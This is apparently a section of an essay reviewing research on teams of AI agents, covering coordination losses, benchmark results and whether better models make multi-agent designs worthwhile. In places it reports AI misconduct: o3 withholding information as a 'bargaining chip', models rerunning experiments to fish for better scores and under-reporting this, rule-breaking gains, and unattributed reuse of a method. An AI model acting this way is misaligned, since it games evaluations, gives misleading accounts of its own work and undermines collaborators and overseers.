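*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested coordination on a smaller scale, with 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually affected overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. They succeeded only if the combined program passed the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

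Messages took up to a fifth of the agents' steps. They significantly reduced conflicting edits for most models but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines, but less good at agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents kept to separate lines but never discussed the values their code would use.

The researchers examined 50 failed runs by hand. In 42%, the run failed because one agent carried on as if the other's work didn't exist, even though the other had clearly described it. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had said it would. The remaining 26% failed because of poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

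A later version of the paper compares the agents with people. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved about three, so Khatua and colleagues conclude that splitting the work is not the root of the problem. This supports the CAIS reply because it suggests that a better collaborator could avoid most of the loss. The original tests used models from 2025, and the messages that Mediratta and colleagues collected from Claude Opus 4.8 were much more to the point. But the newer agents also failed to act on what they had agreed. Some ended up with conflicting edits because each had left the merging to the other.

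### Where the savings came from

Better models account for much of the improvement in writing and merging code. Carlini had given the same compiler project to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't handle any large real program. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Each group of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed over 850 changes but merged few of them, while groups running newer models merged most of theirs. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview did this largely by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and merged most of their changes. All the games were bad, and it made little difference whether the prompt assigned roles or put one agent in charge.

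In Cursor's SQLite project, Lin ran the same models under the old system and the new one, so the difference in results shows how much depended on the designers. After four hours, the new system's runs passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, while the old system's passed between 11% and 77%. With Grok 4.5 in every role, the old system accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts in under two hours, and Cursor paused it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

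The improvements included shared design documents, a way to split up files that had grown too large, and a rule that planners must not leave the same design decision to two groups. Cursor's staff came up with these by watching what went wrong. They used AI to search the logs, so AI may be able to do some of this work too, but Lin credits people with the judgement and direction.

Tests also helped a great deal, provided that they covered the combined work. Mediratta and colleagues included pairs of requests whose edits to the same code conflicted, though a careful programmer could satisfy both. A single Opus 4.8 agent satisfied both requests 62% of the time, and 98% of the time when it could run the tests for both. Two agents working in parallel succeeded 16% of the time, and 38% when each could run the tests for its own request.

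The effort needed to keep parallel work consistent in meaning has fallen much less. A lab can avoid some of this effort by having agents take turns. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, success on the incompatible requests rose from 16% to 54%, with about the same number of tokens but more waiting. Extra context didn't reliably help. When the second agent could also see the history of edits, it overwrote the first agent's work twice as often, apparently because it mistook those edits for failed attempts at its own task.

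The services in the document-ordering experiment already take turns, so they would avoid many of these collisions. But Mediratta and colleagues point out that open-ended research lacks tests that can reliably show whether the combined work is correct. The lab could have tested whether a restarted run kept its documents in order, if it had thought of the problem. To test for the right meaning of "short", somebody would first have had to notice that the word had two meanings.

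## Does measured overhead fall as models improve?

When a team of agents fails at a task, the cause may be poor coordination or the difficulty of the task. Several experiments separate the two by giving the same problem to one agent with all the information and to a team whose members each have part of it. If the defenders of CAIS are right, the gap between the single agent's score and the team's should shrink as models improve.

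### Two copies with half the information each

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple test in which two copies of a model get the same maze, with about half of the squares hidden from each, and must exchange messages to agree on a route. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse in pairs than alone. In one failed run between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row then column and the other read them as column then row. The start and the goal both lay on the diagonal, where row and column numbers are equal, so the mistake didn't show at first.

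Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the test to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models. They define the tax for a model M on a task T as

tax(M, T) = s_solo(M, T) − s_pair(M, T),

where s_solo is the average score of one agent with the whole puzzle and s_pair is the average score of two copies with half each. Scores run from 0 to 1 with partial credit, and each average covers 50 runs. The single agent gets one chance to review its answer, because a pair's conversation gives it several. If the agent scores 0.90 and the pair 0.70, the tax is 0.20, or 22% of the solo score.

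Pairs lost the most on spatial puzzles such as mazes, where one early misunderstanding can ruin the rest of the route. The average loss was 44% of the solo score on these puzzles, 24% on relational puzzles, such as tracing ancestors when each agent knows half of a family tree, and 15% on constraint puzzles, such as scheduling meetings around people's availability. The order was the same for every model.

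Some of this loss might come from the difficulty of merging two partial descriptions, which an integrated agent could face too. To measure that part, Sun and colleagues had one agent merge both halves alone, which lowered scores by only 0.03 to 0.05. Splitting the halves between two agents lowered scores by a further 0.10 to 0.27, so at least 80% of the loss came from having to work through a partner.

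The weakest models lost about half of their solo score when working in pairs. GPT-5 lost 6%, scoring 0.994 alone and 0.932 in pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 8%, scoring 0.945 alone and 0.869 in pairs. On constraint puzzles, pairs of Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the single agent. This is good evidence that overhead falls as models improve, since the stronger models lost less on the same puzzles without any special coordination tools.

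The evidence for the trend is mixed, though. Sun and colleagues report that the tax always falls as capability rises, but they rank the models by the size of the loss and give no separate measure of capability. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models usually collaborated better, but Grok 3 and Kimi K2 did worse than the smaller Grok 3 mini.

The comparison may also overstate how much progress over time would help. Several of the weak models are smaller, cheaper versions of stronger ones, and developers often make such models by distillation, or training on a larger model's outputs. Davidson and colleagues found especially large losses in distilled models, and suspect that distillation damages more than rare knowledge. Part of the difference between GPT-5 and a small model could therefore come from how developers shrink models.

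GPT-5's solo score of 0.994 is also near the maximum, so any improvement by its pairs would reduce the tax on these puzzles. The tax on harder puzzles could still be large, and a lab with better models will probably give them harder work.

### How the conversations fail

Sun and colleagues identify four steps that successful pairs usually took and failed pairs often skipped:

- Grounding, or stating only what one of the agents can see or has worked out from the evidence. In a street-map puzzle, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns of its own map and reported walls in the wrong places. Its partner never questioned the list, and the errors ended up in their route.
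- Querying, or asking the partner for a missing fact. Two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle, never asked for one, and filled in one of 12 cells correctly.
- Integration, or writing down the combined picture before deciding. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first move through a maze and then stopped.
- Re-derivation, in which the partner works through the answer again before accepting it. In another maze, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map with a wall in it, proposed a route straight through that wall, and ended the conversation before its partner could check.

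A language model judged which steps each pair had taken, and its judgements agreed reasonably well with those of four human experts. About two thirds of failed runs lacked at least two of the four steps, while another 13% included all four steps.

To test whether the missing steps caused the failures, Sun and colleagues added four rules to the agents' instructions. Agents had to cite a source for every figure, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and wait for the partner to redo the work before finishing. The rules recovered 38% of the tax, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 52%. A separate comparison in the appendix shows a smaller gain, from 0.402 to 0.439. Conversations took fewer turns but contained 43% more text, so the extra success came with higher token use.

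A rule like the second one might have helped the lab in the document-ordering experiment, because the coding service could have asked what "short" meant. Since the rules helped without any change to the model, some coordination overhead comes from poor habits. Developers can fix those habits with better instructions or training, without waiting for more intelligent models.

What agents send each other matters too. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compare agents that exchange only their preferred answer with agents that exchange probabilities. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob must make a yes-or-no decision from three clues, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equal to +1 or −1. Alice knows the first and third and Bob knows the second. The probability that "yes" is correct is

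p = 0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1. Alice starts at 0.70, because the terms that involve Bob's clue average out to zero. Bob hears this, subtracts 0.15 and gets 0.55. If he replies only "yes", Alice can't tell what his clue was, so she stays with "yes". If he replies "0.55", she can work out that b₂ is −1, subtract another 0.10 and get 0.45, so "no" is the better answer. Exchanging only answers leads to the wrong decision for a quarter of all combinations of clues.

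When Shi and colleagues tested language models on split mazes, the models' stated probabilities often helped no more than bare answers because the probabilities were unreliable. Correcting them based on how often each model had been right improved results for every model tested. A service's report that an odd training curve is "probably not a bug" would likewise be more useful if the lab knew how often such reports were right.

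Labs may also want to save money by pairing a strong model with a cheap one. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.352 and two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.932. A mixed pair scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which model went first. Both scores are above the midpoint of 0.64, so the strong model partly compensated for the weak one, but they are well below the score for two strong models. Pairing nano with Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the same pattern.

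Davidson and colleagues found that a strong model could recover much of a weaker pair's lost performance by handling the first few messages. Those messages set up a shared way to describe the maze, which the weaker model could then follow. But in Sun and colleagues' mixed pairs, having the stronger model speak first gave no consistent advantage, and the pair with GPT-5 did better when nano spoke first.

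### From two agents to a hundred

Most research systems would have more than two components. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 computing tasks, with the data divided equally among them. They define relative coordination cost as

RCC = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate).

If a single agent with all the data succeeds 80% of the time and a team succeeds 41%, the team's success rate is 49% lower than the single agent's. The tasks have three levels of difficulty. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. The middle level includes running totals, where each agent depends mainly on its neighbours. The hardest level includes sorting, where any agent may need data from any other.

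| Agents | Relative cost, easiest level | Relative cost, middle level | Relative cost, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

At the middle level, the single agent's success rate fell from 30% to 13%, while the teams' fell from 6% to 5%. The total amount of data grew with the team, so the single agent's task got harder too. The fall from 80% to 62% therefore doesn't mean that teams of 100 coordinated better.

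The exact percentages are doubtful. Liu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their figures for GPT-OSS-120B, the model to which they attribute these results, don't seem to match. The table implies an average success rate of about 62% for teams of two, but elsewhere they report 34% for two copies of that model. The general decline is better supported, because all three models in the study did much worse in large teams.

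Across all team sizes, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 37% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 17% and Qwen3-Next 8%. Teams of 100 DeepSeek agents succeeded about 30% as often as teams of two, compared with 19% for GPT-OSS and 8% for Qwen. So the strongest model lost the smallest share of its success as teams grew, but it still lost most of it. Some of that decline reflects the extra data, but we can't tell how much because Liu and colleagues tabulate single-agent scores for only one model.

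The agents rarely ran out of room for messages. DeepSeek agents used an average of 7.5% of their context windows. Agents often exchanged the right information but then combined it badly or answered too soon. One agent submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. Some teams spontaneously developed a leader, which Liu and colleagues define as an agent that receives more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. On the hardest tasks, none of those teams succeeded, compared with a third of the teams without a leader. Liu and colleagues think the leaders had too much material to process, though teams already in trouble may also have been more likely to turn to a leader.

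A different design may avoid part of this decline. In *SILO-BENCH*, DeepSeek agents did worse with shared files than with messages. But *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), from researchers at Meta, describes a shared workspace designed to reduce how much each agent must read and keep poor work from burying useful information. On four other kinds of task, this workspace outperformed systems based on messages or a central coordinator, used less computation, and kept scaling up to 128 agents. These tasks are too different from those in *SILO-BENCH* for a direct comparison, but the result makes it unlikely that every large team must collapse.

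Adding agents to a team can lower accuracy even when every agent has the full question. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, by Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), teams of one to eight agents discussed the question in turn for three rounds, and then the first agent gave the answer. With small models, accuracy tended to fall as soon as a second agent joined. With models about ten times as large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the team grew.

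Longer conversations could have caused the decline, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with filler text that made every conversation equally long. The pattern remained. On abstract algebra, the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. But each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the scores for four and eight agents differ by only four answers out of 51. The results suggest that a model needs some minimum ability before teamwork helps, but they don't precisely identify the best team size.

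Wu and colleagues, who found the lowest token use per agent at around eight agents, also found that their coordinator-based design completed 84% of the required functions in a set of web applications. MetaGPT, an earlier multi-agent system, completed 51%, but the coordinator-based design used four times as many tokens. In a separate comparison with Claude Code, a single coding agent, the design completed 86% against 82%, using nearly the same number of tokens but taking about a third longer. Wu and colleagues didn't test the design at different team sizes or with models of different ability, and their token counts combine coordination with the work itself. Their results show that organisation matters, but not whether better models reduce the overhead.

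### When agents could help but don't

Models also have to share information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tests whether they do in a game that gives them almost no reason to withhold it. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds, and each starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece, and agents can request and send pieces without limit.

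An agent loses no money by helping, because it keeps a copy of what it sends and earns money only from the tasks it completes itself. Each agent is instructed to maximise the group's revenue, so it should request what it needs, send what others ask for and submit tasks as soon as they are ready. A simple program that does this completes about 204 tasks.

To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the program made all the requests and the models only had to answer them. In another, the program answered every request, and the models had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. They also ran the normal game with 20 agents. The table shows output as a percentage of what the program achieves with the same number of agents.

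| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 30% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 18% |

OpenAI's o3 knew how to play, since it reached 95% when it didn't have to answer requests. Its private notes suggest that it chose to withhold information. About 39% of them mentioned holding information back, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The researchers found no such notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output.

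The case against o3-mini is weaker. It answered 95% of requests in the normal game, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. Its low score with automated requests may mean that it couldn't cope with so many at once.

General ability had almost no correlation with output across the study's eight models, though that is too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The contrast between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still shows that a capable model can be very helpful or very unhelpful. Better models won't necessarily cooperate more unless developers also train them to, or design the system so that sharing doesn't depend on an agent's choice.

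Doubling the team from 10 to 20 agents made cooperation less efficient for six of the eight models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 completed more tasks in total, but a smaller share of what was possible. DeepSeek-R1 completed no more tasks with the larger team.

### Why small losses can still add up

These findings are compatible because a more capable model usually loses less in each exchange, but a larger team has more exchanges and more material to combine. If each of the lab's five handoffs lost 6% of the success rate, as GPT-5 pairs did, and the losses compounded, the lab would keep 73% of its success rate. It would keep 3% if each of the five handoffs lost half, and 5% if there were 50 handoffs at 6% each. Agents may also be unwilling to share, since an agent can understand a request perfectly and still ignore it.

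Most of the models in these experiments are old by late 2026. Li and colleagues used models from 2024, and the sharing game and *SILO-BENCH* used models from 2025 or earlier. Sun and colleagues included the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but several of their other models date from 2024 or 2025.

Evidence from newer models is mixed. Claude Mythos 5 did far better than the other models in Anthropic's test of whether four agents could pool their facts. But *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports average scores of about 6% in a simulated world where agents must gather resources and build things together. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the language models on construction, with only 7%. Agents found it easier to finish what another had started than to act at the same moment. These tasks also require spatial reasoning that single agents find hard, so the low scores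 don't measure coordination alone.

Split puzzles differ from research in ways that could make coordination look harder or easier than it would be in a lab. Experimenters divide the information without regard to which parts belong together, often at random. A lab can put closely related work in one service, and it may have too much material for any single agent to handle well. On the other hand, agents in a puzzle are given the question and told that their partner has the missing half, and a program can check the answer. In the document-ordering experiment, the search service left out an appendix before anyone had proposed the experiment that made it important, so the other services had no reason to request it.

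## Does a better model help the team or the single agent more?

A better model can reduce coordination losses and still make teams less worthwhile, because it also improves the single agent. In a hypothetical example, a weak model solves 30% of a lab's tasks when one agent works alone. A team of copies would solve 60% without coordination losses, but misunderstandings and faulty merges reduce that by 20 points, to 40%. A stronger model solves 80% alone. A team of its copies would solve 88% without coordination losses, but these reduce that by 10 points, to 78%. The coordination loss has halved, but the lab now does better with the single agent.

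The team lost its advantage because the stronger agent left fewer failures for a team to fix. Let p be the single agent's success rate, f the share of its failures that a team would fix if coordination were free, and c the loss to coordination. The team's net gain is

f(1 − p) − c.

With the weak model, the team gains 10 points (0.43 × 0.70 − 0.20). With the strong one, it loses 2 points (0.40 × 0.20 − 0.10). The share of failures that a team could fix hardly changed, but the failure rate fell by a factor of 3.5 and the coordination loss only by a factor of 2. So on a fixed set of tasks, the reply to critics of CAIS works only if coordination losses fall roughly as fast as the single agent's failures. In the split puzzles, GPT-5 pairs lost only about six points, but a single GPT-5 was already within one point of the maximum.

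### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though one model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and design. There were five designs:

- a single agent
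- independent agents, which work in parallel without communicating while a program joins their outputs at the end
- a centralised team, which works through a coordinator
- a decentralised team, whose members debate until they agree
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct messages between members.

Every design had the same tools, instructions and total computation. A team therefore had to divide among its members the computation that a single agent had to itself, and any computation it used for messages left less for the work.

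Kim and colleagues measured overhead by counting turns, or steps of reasoning and response. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average. Independent agents took 58% more, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrids 515% more. The paper also describes these figures as larger token budgets, which seems inconsistent with a fixed total. They more likely reflect how finely each design divided the same budget.

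The table shows average success rates for single agents and centralised teams.

| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | −19% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50% |

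The centralised team's 80.8% improvement on financial analysis was the largest gain for any design. The largest loss was 70.0%, when independent agents lowered the crafting success rate from 57% to 17%. Across all teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%.

Records of individual runs suggest why these two kinds of task had such different results. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, looked briefly at company filings and then worked through other sources one at a time without covering enough of them. A team assigned regulatory news to one agent, filings to another and the effects on operations to a third. Each could work without waiting for the others, and the coordinator combined what they found.

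A single agent crafted a wall from a stone called diorite in three steps. It looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to do the crafting. Only the crafting role was necessary, because looking up the recipe took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages.

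In the document-ordering experiment, several services could read different papers at the same time. But nobody can analyse a training curve until a run has produced it, and the analysis depends on details of the code.

Coordinators did catch some mistakes. Single agents failed to use something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Kim and Liu (2026) highlighted larger differences, with independent agents amplifying errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Those numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures create. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, they found amplification of only 1.1 to 1.3 times.

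### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues report that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They got this number from a regression, a formula that predicts success rates from features of the model, the task and the team. In that formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z,

where z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when z = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, more agents should help, and above it they should do harm. On the software and command-line tasks, this rule was right for 94% of the combinations of model and task set, or 15 out of 16.

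The threshold's location is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the −0.236 is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The −0.236 is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the dependence between results from the same task set. The formula accounts for about 37% of the variation in combinations it wasn't fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). The software and command-line sets had only 20 tasks per combination, so a typical success rate there could be off by 20 points in either direction.

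The results also include clear exceptions. A coordinator raised success by 81% on financial analysis and lowered it by 19% on command-line tasks, though single agents did about equally well on both. OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone on financial analysis, just above the threshold, and 79% in centralised teams. A team has more room to improve on a single agent that often fails, but whether it does depends at least as much on how the work can be divided.

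The study gives some direct evidence that stronger models do best in smaller teams. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. But even the best models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old, and newer ones have long overtaken them.

The researchers seem to have changed their interpretation of the results. Kim and Liu wrote in January 2026 that smarter models accelerate the need for multi-agent systems, if the design is right. The title of the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. The paper describes the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

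### Three generations of one model

Lyu and colleagues used newer models and did not cap the teams' spending, which is closer to how people use these products. They drew 30 random tasks from ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy that it can run. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a main agent could start up to 20 subagents. The score is the percentage of hidden tests that the finished program passes. They also ran both setups on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, including the ten hard tasks from the random sample.

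| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent's score, 30 random tasks | 76.2 | 69.5 | 79.5 |
| Mean gain from subagents, 30 random tasks | +1.2 | +1.5 | +4.7 |
| Median gain, the ten hard tasks among them | +2.0 | +5.6 | +8.4 |
| Mean gain, 16 hard tasks | +8.8 | +6.0 | +2.8 |
| Median gain, 16 hard tasks | +4.9 | +6.7 | +3.1 |
| Team's cost as a multiple of the single agent's, random tasks | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

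Teams scored slightly higher than single agents in every model generation, but they cost much more. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the average cost was $5.50 for a single agent and $14.30 for a team. After spending $3, single agents averaged 76 points and teams averaged 1, because hardly any teams had a working program yet. On another set of 30 tasks, where agents had only a written specification, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams scored 2.9 points higher than single agents at 3.8 times the cost.

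Lyu and colleagues conclude that the gain from subagents on hard tasks is shrinking, from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which is consistent with the invented example. But on the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain rose over the same generations. The mean gain on all 30 random tasks rose too, to 4.7 points, although more than half of that came from one program, on which the single agent scored 13 and the team 88.

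Neither trend is very reliable, because two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and most comparisons use one to three runs. GPT-6 Sol was also no better alone than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the fall from 8.8 to 6.0 can't be due to a better single agent. The study's evidence about why teams gain is more informative than its trend, because it suggests what a single agent would need to catch up.

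On a hard task called atlas, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped when its program passed 47% of the hidden tests, while a team reached 77%. The single agent reached 75% when the researchers added one sentence telling it to try out everything the original program could do before writing its own. Across the hard tasks, the sentence raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, while subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. The median gain from the sentence was only 1.3 points, though, so most of the improvement came from a few tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol worked about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol before stopping. Working alone, it scored 88% on atlas, and subagents added just 2 points.

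Lyu and colleagues ran agents for up to 20 hours on three hard tasks. Single agents slowed down as their conversations grew, and made small changes to the same code with little effect. The researchers then compared agents that resumed the old conversation with agents that started a new one from the same code. The fresh agents were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, though the final scores were close in five. In the other, a resumed GPT-6.1 Sol agent spent an hour checking only the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it passed no more tests than before. The fresh agents read the notes and the manual, tried a wide range of inputs, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. A new team that started from the same code improved sooner but did no better for the same money.

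**Modular code.** On delta, a tool for viewing the differences between files, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file. The team used 22 files and scored clearly higher at equal cost. Newer single agents often divide their code without help. In the long runs, the median number of files rose from one with GPT-5.6 Sol to 21 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The link between modular code and the higher score is only a correlation, because nobody tested a long run in which a single agent had to write modules but didn't receive the team's other instructions.

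Dividing the code can also leave a necessary part assigned to no agent. In an extra experiment on Lua, a programming language, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent had provided it. The missing access accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent's program passed.

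A single agent can at least partly acquire all three advantages through better training, a one-sentence instruction or a cleared conversation. But single agents haven't fully caught up. In a smaller trial with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten random ProgramBench tasks, teams scored 95.5 and single agents 90.7, though the teams cost 3.1 times as much. On three hard tasks, the teams gained 13 to 19 points.

A lab could spend extra money on a team of agents or on letting a single agent think for longer. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared the two options on a benchmark of coding tasks, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in scores was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort.

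### Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents

Companies that build AI products have started to merge their agents. *Building agents* (Anthropic, October 2026) advises business customers to consider merging subagents back into the main agent. Many companies had built a separate subagent for each team or type of problem, so that the system copied the company's organisation chart. One company used about a dozen specialist subagents in a product for its own customers, but they slowed the product down and the company found it hard to keep their tone consistent.

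Anthropic recommends a single agent with "skills", which are instruction packages that the agent loads only when a task needs them. In its comparisons across several businesses, this design frequently produced better results than a team of subagents or one agent with an enormous prompt, and it was often cheaper and faster. Reviewers of the more elaborate designs often found that most of the structure "was doing work the model no longer needed done for it". KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German report on Anthropic's article, adds that one customer measured a single agent with skills running roughly twice as fast as its multi-agent system.

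This is some of the best evidence that better models can make a division of labour obsolete, because it comes from systems that businesses used. But it isn't a controlled experiment. The customers are anonymous, and many presumably had badly designed subagents. Anthropic still uses subagents in many of its products, including its research system. It recommends them when too much material measurably degrades a single agent's performance, when several tasks can run in parallel with fresh contexts, or when a single agent struggles with conflicting instructions or too many tools.

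Processing a company's invoices and returns is also fairly routine work. If a single agent can already handle each type of request, a team has few failures to fix, while in research it has more.

### Organising agents to solve hard mathematics

The best recent evidence for teams comes from mathematics. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level questions. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a more carefully designed organisation solved 78%.

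The design drew on research about human organisations. Lattimer and colleagues had noticed that agents who work together tend to settle too early on one line of reasoning, which they call an idea basin. Once every agent is refining the same flawed approach, further discussion doesn't help. The new organisation works in phases, in which agents explore alternatives instead of staying with the first approach, and a team checks each promising answer. This combines some of the benefit of independent work during exploration with the benefit of collaboration during checking.

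The three percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 of the 23 problems. A difference of five problems is weak evidence. Even if the team of four solved everything that the independent agents did plus five more, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the two designs were equally good. The full difference of ten problems is stronger evidence. In the least favourable case, where the two designs' solutions overlap as little as possible, that probability is about 4%.

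All three results come from groups of agents, so they are stronger evidence that organisation matters than that a team beats a single agent. A single agent with the same total computation might also have tried several approaches and checked its answers. But it would have had to do so in one continuous line of work, and the long coding runs suggest that agents working this way tend to get stuck.

Lattimer and colleagues also ran the same ten agents on another set of tasks, either as one group or as several separate teams. The better structure gained up to 13 points, but which one was better depended on the task. Organisation can therefore make a large difference even with one of the newest models, but a lab has to choose the structure to suit the task.

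### Do teams keep paying where single agents fail?

These findings would be consistent if teams stop helping on tasks that single agents have mastered but still help on harder ones. Single agents solved 35% of the financial tasks and independent agents solved 35% of the mathematics problems, so both left room for improvement. Subagents also gained more on the hard ProgramBench tasks than on the easy ones in every generation. As models improve, a lab can move its teams to problems that are still too hard, so the failure rate need not fall.

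The command-line tasks are a counterexample, since single agents failed two thirds of them and adding a coordinator made results worse. Among the coding tasks with only a written specification, subagents also helped less on the hard ones. Lyu and colleagues suspect that subagents help mostly by running extra checks, and that those checks need a working program to compare against. So for a team to help where a single agent fails, the work has to divide well and the team needs some way to tell good results from bad ones.

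Open-ended research clearly meets the requirement that single agents fail. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch allowed for slower training and excluded gains from breaking the rules. Claude Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

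Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Newer models still fell short, even though they had probably seen the paper during training. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the published method but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by reconstructing part of the method, without mentioning where it came from.

The test didn't include teams, so it shows that there is room for them to help but not that they would. In the mathematics experiment, the improvement seems to have come from trying several approaches and having a separate check. A research team could explore more training methods in parallel, and a separate service could examine every claim before anyone built on it. That would have been useful in this test, because both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Claude Fable 5 described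 the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing.

But a larger team could make this problem worse. Suppose that a useless method's score varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 10 runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points too high. A team that runs more experiments and reports only the best result will therefore exaggerate more than a single agent. Whether a team helps with research like this probably depends on how well it checks its work, and a noisy training score is harder to check than the answer to a mathematics problem.

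### Do teams of identical agents support CAIS?

Nearly all of these teams consist of copies of one general model, but they are still relevant to CAIS, which Drexler presented as a large collection of different services. Drexler defines a service by its bounded task and resources, not by how its developers trained it. A copy of GPT-6.1 Sol that rebuilds one module, reports back and stops fits that definition. When such teams outperform one agent, the results support the claim that bounded pieces of work can together achieve more than a single continuing effort.

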